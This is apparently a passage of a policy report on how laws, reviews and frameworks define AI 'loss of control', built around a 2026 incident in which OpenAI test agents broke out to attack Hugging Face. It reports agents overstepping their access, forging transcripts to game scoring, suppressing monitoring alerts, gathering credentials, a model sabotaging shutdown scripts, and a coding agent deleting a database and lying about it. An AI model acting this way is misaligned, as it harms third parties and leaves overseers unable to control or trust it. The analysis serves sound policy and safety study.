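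The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. This lets Bonta avoid the injury condition. He can argue that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading people about its safeguards, and that its practices created a public nuisance by endangering the public. Neither argument requires a judge to decide what "loss of control" means. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and repayment of money that people and organisations lost. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

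### One event under five definitions

The verdicts below are readings of the texts, not rulings. No court or regulator has applied most of these definitions to the case.

| Text | Was it a loss of control? | Deciding point | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No known death or injury | No duty to report it as a loss of control |
| Code of Practice | Probably, on the wording | OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents | A risk to assess, if the Code covers the models |
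| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | The companies regained control within days, without extreme cost | No legal duty, since the report is not a law |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents went beyond their intended scope | Evidence for the Department of Energy to evaluate, if the bill passed |
| Apollo Research's three degrees | No, only a "deviation" | Known damage is far below $1.4 billion | No legal duty |

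The Hugging Face incident most clearly counts as loss of control under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. One agent, in its reasoning, described attacking Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope", which is very nearly the bill's wording. The agents also acted against their restrictions and got around oversight, and any one of these three behaviors would be enough under the bill.

The Safety Report's definition is harder to apply. For several days the agents arguably did operate outside anyone's control, since OpenAI did not know what they were doing and Hugging Face could protect only its own servers. But the case falls outside the definition because regaining control was not costly enough, as OpenAI could stop the runs once it understood what was happening. OpenAI later paused some training and held back its largest planned run, at what it calls significant cost, but it did so to prevent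 another escape rather than to end this one.

By the figures Stix and colleagues use, the case is a deviation, not a loss of control. It is a good test of their boundary, because hundreds of agents working together against a real company seem much closer to what people fear than a deleted database does. Both count as deviations because neither cost enough.

The Code's definition fits because it requires people to lose only one of three abilities, and OpenAI plainly could not direct the agents reliably. Scale is less of an obstacle than it was for the deleted database, since so many developers depend on Hugging Face. But the Code's duties may not have applied, because the model that drove the attack was an internal research prototype, and the AI Act does not cover models that companies use only for research and development before putting them on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller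 part, was apparently already a product, so the Code might apply through that model. If it did, the serious breach would have triggered the five-day deadline.

SB 53 is not quite as clear as Snow's answer suggests. He was right that the agents' cyberattack doesn't fit loss of control. It also doesn't fit the second item, harm from a catastrophic risk. The agents acted without meaningful human oversight, but nothing suggests the damage came near $1 billion.

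Deception is the item open to argument. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small forgeries. The test was designed to draw out hacking, not forgery, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. Bonta's office could argue that a scorer is part of a developer's monitoring, and that 700 agents attacking real infrastructure show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to pass a test, and that a scorer's purpose isn't safety. Snow spoke on 10 August, sixteen days before METR published its findings.

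A later disclosure fits the deception item better. Boone, citing the lawsuit, reports that OpenAI said in early October it had discovered that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. No evaluation was involved, as far as the report shows, and the target was monitoring in the ordinary sense. To count, the behavior would still have to demonstrate a greater catastrophic risk.

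California politicians and OpenAI have noticed how little SB 53 covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of the cases triggered the law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener thinks it was a mistake to pass a law too narrow to cover the OpenAI hack. SB 1047 might have covered it, if someone could have shown that the agents increased the risk of a critical harm.

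### What people called it

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the event a "security incident" and "an unprecedented cyber incident". Five weeks later, it called the event a "warning shot" that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". It also wrote that models were approaching capabilities that "could allow for real loss of control". The word "real" suggests that OpenAI did not count July's events as real loss of control. It usually calls the agents' behaviour "misaligned", and it also used "misalignment" in its reply to the lawsuit.

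OpenAI may be sincere in choosing "misalignment" over "loss of control". Its engineers presumably have something like the Safety Report's definition in mind, and by that definition they are correct. But the choice also suits the company, because "misalignment" describes a property of a model, one that OpenAI says every major laboratory has found, while "loss of control" prompts readers to ask who was supposed to be in control.

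Other officials mostly avoided the phrase. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers about a "security breach", according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a term that would apply equally well to an attack by human hackers. In KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois worry about models "going rogue", a description that Bonta rejects in his complaint.

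### What "weakly plausible" is a verdict on

The choice of meaning also affects what counts as evidence. Risto Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of experiments on AI models published in October 2026. The review covers 19 studies and models available up to mid-2025.

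The team began with eight properties that could help a system escape control:

- agency, meaning the ability to pursue complex goals independently
- autonomous replication, or copying itself without help
- goal misgeneralisation, as in the agent that learned to go to a spot instead of finding the coin
- persuasion
- reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating
- self-preservation
- situational awareness, or knowing what it is and what situation it is in
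- strategic deception

Three of the authors then rated each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, such as deception rather than text the model has memorised. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. A single "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence "speculative". If most ratings were cautious, the finding was considered weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on its direction. It was considered highly plausible or highly implausible only if most ratings were good.

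The team rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, while reward hacking had two studies. The two studies of replication had opposite results, so the team called that property speculative. The team rated situational awareness weakly implausible, but stricter scoring makes it highly implausible, and more generous scoring could make it weakly plausible.

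"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a low probability. The main weakness was that most of the tests were artificial, and no study achieved high external validity. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous properties ever will, since no responsible researcher would release a self-copying model onto the internet to see how far it spread. The sample may also lean towards alarming results, because the team chose studies partly for their influence. According to the review, even a sample with that bias supported only a weak verdict.

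The verdict that "loss of control is weakly plausible" covers only part of loss of control over a system's behaviour. Uuk and colleagues looked for systems that seek power and resist correction without anyone intending it, so they left out erratic systems, sabotage and the gradual handover of decisions. Their eight properties are little help in judging whether a thief can copy a model's weights or whether states can stop weapons knowledge from spreading, though persuasion and replication also matter for misuse. A minister who applied the verdict to custody would be badly wrong, because a developer loses custody every time it publishes a model's weights.

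### What July's events add

The break-in bears most on external validity, where the review found the evidence weakest, because the agents attacked Hugging Face's real servers rather than a test environment. It adds most to the evidence on reward hacking, which the review could not confirm had emerged under natural conditions. Here, reward hacking led hundreds of agents to attack a real company. The forged transcripts add some evidence of strategic deception, though the forgeries were small. The agents also reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score them, which suggests some situational awareness, even though they got an important detail wrong. Neither the message board nor the break-in shows that a model can copy itself and survive elsewhere, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention any weights leaving the company.

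The incident shows what such agents can do with weak safeguards, but it is a poor guide to how often they would do it in ordinary use. The test asked the agents to hack, and OpenAI had removed protections that customers' agents have. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the main message board, and some of those that found it refused to join in.

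Still, "weakly plausible" now looks too cautious for loss of control as Uuk and colleagues define it. That has happened, because in July OpenAI could neither reliably predict nor steer its agents. The narrower, power-seeking form they set out to assess is harder to judge. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which is at least a limited form of seeking power. Under the Safety Report's stricter definition, the break-in is evidence about some elements of loss of control but not an example of it.

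The review recommends incident reporting as one way to get better evidence than laboratories can provide. Which incidents such a system collects depends on its definition. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If nobody has been injured, the first report could record no losses of control, even though the state's attorney general counts more than 80 at a single company.

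## Should the phrase be defined, split up or left open?

Legislators and diplomats who need a term for incidents like OpenAI's can define "loss of control", replace it with narrower terms, or leave it open and hope that people who read it differently will still agree on what to do.

### One definition for everyone

Stix and colleagues want a definition that officials can act on. Without one, they warn, people may "cry wolf" over minor faults until the public dismisses the whole subject as speculation, and officials may miss early warnings. The second worry already looks justified. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff learned of the message board its agents had built and decided to let the test continue. They might have stopped it if a written rule had classed forbidden channels between agents as a loss of control.

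A definition that includes more early warnings also tends to include more trivial faults. Suppose a regulator counts only incidents that cause at least $1 million of damage. Lowering the threshold to $1,000 would include more of both, while raising it to $1 billion would exclude more of both. Damage is a particularly bad way to identify early warnings, which are useful because most of the damage hasn't happened yet.

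Stix and colleagues partly recognise this. They exclude "deviations" from loss of control, but add that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine". By their figures the break-in at Hugging Face was a deviation, and it was also the clearest warning so far. Aviation deals with the same problem by using two terms. Under international rules, an "accident" involves death, serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft, while a "serious incident" is one in which an accident nearly happened. Investigators learn from both without having to class near misses as accidents.

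The right definition also depends on its use. An official deciding whether to cut the power to a city's data centres should want a very strict definition, but a loose one is better for collecting reports of near misses. The 2026 Safety Report's wording suits the emergency plan that Gruetzemacher built on it, but it would be nearly useless in a reporting law, because developers would have nothing to report until it was too late.

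Any definition precise enough to apply will probably cover only one of the four senses. The definitions in the Code of Practice and the Safety Report, for example, both leave out a thief who runs a stolen model competently and a country that can no longer govern itself without AI. Chin and colleagues' definition of control is broad enough for all four senses, but under it a commuter whose bus is late has also lost control.

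### Narrower terms

Several proposals from late 2025 and 2026 break the phrase into smaller parts. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War. Analysts first listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as massing troops, and then watched for it. An item on such a list is an "indicator", and evidence that it is happening is an "indication". For AI, the list has seven indicators:

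- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of vulnerable people or of other AI systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation
- drift, in which a model gradually becomes less well aligned after release

Officials can look for signs such as self-preservation without first agreeing on what a loss of control is. For example, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 early trials.

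The list still allows false alarms. It classes insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, based on a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Human programmers also write insecure code, and few people would describe that as their employers losing control of them.

The warning levels built on the indicators have a similar problem, because one incident can fit two of them. They run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for an emergency in which corrective measures no longer work. The coding agent that deleted a company's database in 2025 also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and falsely told its user that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case. Isolated incidents in ordinary use belong at level 2, but the description of level 4 includes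 three indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, all of which were present. Because the items in that description are separated by semicolons and a final "and/or", the incident could be placed at either level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues didn't have to choose between the two because they take no position on the current level.

Gruetzemacher classifies loss-of-control events by the response they need. He separates events where recovery is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, and he sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 responses affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 responses restrict networks, groups of data centres or robots. Class 2 responses shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Because a response could do this much harm, officials need to know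 which kind of event they are facing.

His category of "accidental" loss of control is too broad for this purpose. It covers both fast interactions among AI systems and "slow capture", in which institutions come to depend on AI over many years. The automatic circuit-breakers he recommends suit the fast cases, but slow capture has no sudden moment that would trip one, and a society that depends on AI can't safely cut it off. His advice on resilience suits slow capture much better. If a country has backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine, its leaders can switch off AI systems without causing more hardship than people can bear.

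Barrett and colleagues look for the part of a control system that failed. In their basic model, a human controller sends commands to a process that includes AI, and sensors report back. The controller also has a mental picture of how the process works, which may be wrong. A command can be missing when needed, unnecessary, badly timed, or in force for too long or too briefly.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how useful it can be to examine the parts of control separately. OpenAI wrongly believed that the agents were isolated. Its sensors led staff to the message board, but nobody gave the command to stop. Better sensors alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI also needed a rule about what staff must do after an alert. Engineers can reach this conclusion without settling whether the event was a "real" loss of control.

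The model is still simple. Barrett and colleagues leave out regulators, malicious people and interactions among several AI agents, so their analysis cannot yet explain how hundreds of agents came to join one attack. It does touch on human influence over society, because a command can be missing when people depend on a system too much to switch it off.

*Signals in the Noise*, from June 2026, goes further in that direction. It lists twelve traces that outsiders could look for, including public transcripts of odd AI behaviour and traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. One group, made up of procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, might show an institution gradually becoming dependent on AI. The paper rates these as easy to collect but only moderately useful. It also recommends watching how people respond to an AI system, because operators tend to check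 its work less carefully once it has proved helpful. Nobody had tried any of this on a confirmed loss of control when the paper came out, shortly before the break-in.

| Proposal | A system's behaviour | Custody of a model | Proliferation | Human influence over society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | All seven indicators | Only if a model copies itself | No | Discussed, but without an indicator |
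| Gruetzemacher | Yes | Only if a model copies itself | No | Yes, as "slow capture" |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes, for a single system in use | No | No | Only where dependence stops people acting |
| *Signals in the Noise* | Yes | Mainly if a model copies itself | No | Partly, within institutions |

These proposals mostly subdivide the first sense and do much less to separate the four senses from one another. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come closest by distinguishing losing control "of" AI, where it escapes its limits, from losing control "to" AI, where people gradually hand over power. But almost all their indicators are for losing control "of" AI. None of the four proposals covers thieves who copy weights or terrorists who want weapons. This gap would matter in talks with Chinese officials, whose Framework 2.0 put weapons knowledge under *shikong*, though it may not matter in a country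 that already handles these risks as theft and misuse.

### Agreeing without a shared reason

The case for leaving the phrase open draws on an idea from American law. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argues that judges who disagree about justice can still decide cases together because they often agree on a result and a modest reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper theory. He calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people can support a law that protects endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, want stable ecosystems, or think an obscure plant might one day provide a medicine. They can pass the law without settling which reason is best.

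One of his examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write sentencing guidelines. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences based on deterrence, but nobody had detailed enough evidence of what deters. So the commission started from typical past sentences and explained particular departures from them. International agreements can work this way too. According to The New Republic's *Rights of Passage*, the philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in some of the discussions behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, liked to say that people agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

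Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*, though they were writing about researchers rather than governments. Some researchers worried mainly about existing harms, such as biased algorithms, and others about much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas thought both groups could support the same rules on, for example, publishing research that others might misuse. The first group would be concerned about scams and disinformation, and the second about the open development of advanced AI. Stix and Maas recommended such agreements where a problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon.

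Most disputes about AI control meet both conditions, but this isn't an argument for leaving "loss of control" undefined, because Sunstein describes more than one kind of incomplete agreement. People can agree on a measure but not on the reasons for it, as with the endangered species, or on a principle but not on what it requires. Most Americans, for instance, favour racial equality but are divided over affirmative action. Sunstein points out that agreements on a principle leave much of the work to people who were not parties to the agreement and have to apply it later.

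"AI must remain under human control" is an agreement on a principle. Stix and Maas warned against agreeing only on principles. They contrasted a policy, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests, with a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI, which requires little of anyone. An agreement that went no further than such statements would be a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because it would produce no action and still discourage people from discussing their differences.

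Abstract phrases may still be useful in statements of principle. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers agreement on phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to writing constitutions. But constitutions usually come with courts that can decide what their phrases mean. The AI declarations have no such court, so if two governments disagree about what Bletchley's "issues of control" covers, each can keep its own reading.

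### Did Stix change her mind?

Charlotte Stix made the case for incompletely theorised agreements in 2021 and led the 2025 Apollo Research report that called for an actionable definition. The two positions are mostly compatible, because an incompletely theorised agreement can have exact wording while leaving the reasons for it open. Sunstein's own examples include a 60-mile-an-hour speed limit and a fixed legal test of disability for social security benefits. People accept the speed limit without sharing a theory of punishment, and the exact number makes this easier because they don't have to argue about what "too fast" means.

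The *Playbook*'s advice to restrict an AI system's tools and permissions could be the basis of such an agreement. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears a deleted database can both support removing an agent's permission to delete records.

Choosing a definition can reopen the dispute that the agreement was supposed to set aside. If negotiators have to decide whether only catastrophes count, those who worry about catastrophes and those who worry about everyday failures will disagree again. Stix and Maas also described incomplete agreements as a stopgap that might break down when a new case arises. The best solution is probably to define the event that triggers a duty, such as an agent that keeps running after a stop command, and leave "loss of control" out of the operative text.

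### The weapons talks

Diplomats have discussed a similar phrase, "meaningful human control", for more than a decade. Article 36, a British campaign group, began promoting it in 2013 as a test for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments began talks on such weapons in Geneva the next year.

The vagueness helped at first. Countries that wanted a ban and countries that wanted only modest limits could both accept that people should keep some control, and campaigners had a phrase that the public understood. In 2019 the governments in the talks endorsed non-binding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

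But the phrase didn't specify how much control is enough, which is the hardest question. Suppose a soldier launches a drone that circles a valley for six hours and attacks any radar it detects. She chose the valley and the type of target, but not the particular radar, and by the fifth hour an ambulance may have parked beside it. Governments could disagree about whether she had meaningful control. The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is no more exact. By the end of 2025 the talks had still not produced a treaty.

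The main reason was probably that the talks work by consensus and several countries developing these weapons don't want binding limits, rather than the wording. A clearer phrase might only have made those countries refuse sooner, although the others would then have known their position earlier.

### One sentence, four drafts

Suppose a draft declaration contains the sentence "Advanced AI must remain under human control." Almost any government could sign it. The four versions below specify who must control what. Their numbers are only illustrative.

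For control over a system's behaviour:

> A developer must be able to stop any AI agent it runs within ten minutes, using a method the agent cannot alter. If an agent ignores a stop command or bypasses a limit on its access, the developer must report it within 72 hours.

This requires a stop mechanism outside the agent's reach, regular drills and a public office that receives the reports. It applies even if nobody has been hurt. Under this wording, OpenAI would have had to report in late May, when its team noticed forbidden internet access, about seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

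For custody of a model:

> A developer must be able to account for every copy of the weights of its unpublished models, and must report any missing or unauthorised copy within 72 hours.

The security measures here are to give only a short list of people access, limit how much data can leave the network, and have someone outside the company do audits. These apply even if the model is perfectly obedient, but they don't help with published weights, because no developer could keep track of those.

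For proliferation:

> States must have independent experts test whether a new model would seriously help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and must forbid publishing the weights of any model that would.

Governments would need a common test and a way to block a release. Companies that sell access to such a model would also have to check their customers. This draft would be the hardest to get signed, because many companies oppose restrictions on open weights and because any country that refused to sign could publish a model for everyone.

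For human influence over society:

> A public body that uses AI to decide on benefits, taxes or permits must keep enough trained staff to make these decisions without AI, and must make them without AI for one week every year.

This requires a staffing budget, contracts that let the body change suppliers, and some patience from the public during that week. It is also the least complete of the four. It would keep a tax office able to work without AI but would not help people whose labour nobody needs any more. They might need new rules on taxation or on who owns AI companies, which one sentence in a declaration can't provide.

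A government could accept the first draft without saying why. It might fear rogue AI, want to restrain companies, or worry that a neighbour's runaway agent could attack its hospitals. If it then refused the third draft, the other governments would at least know what they disagreed about.
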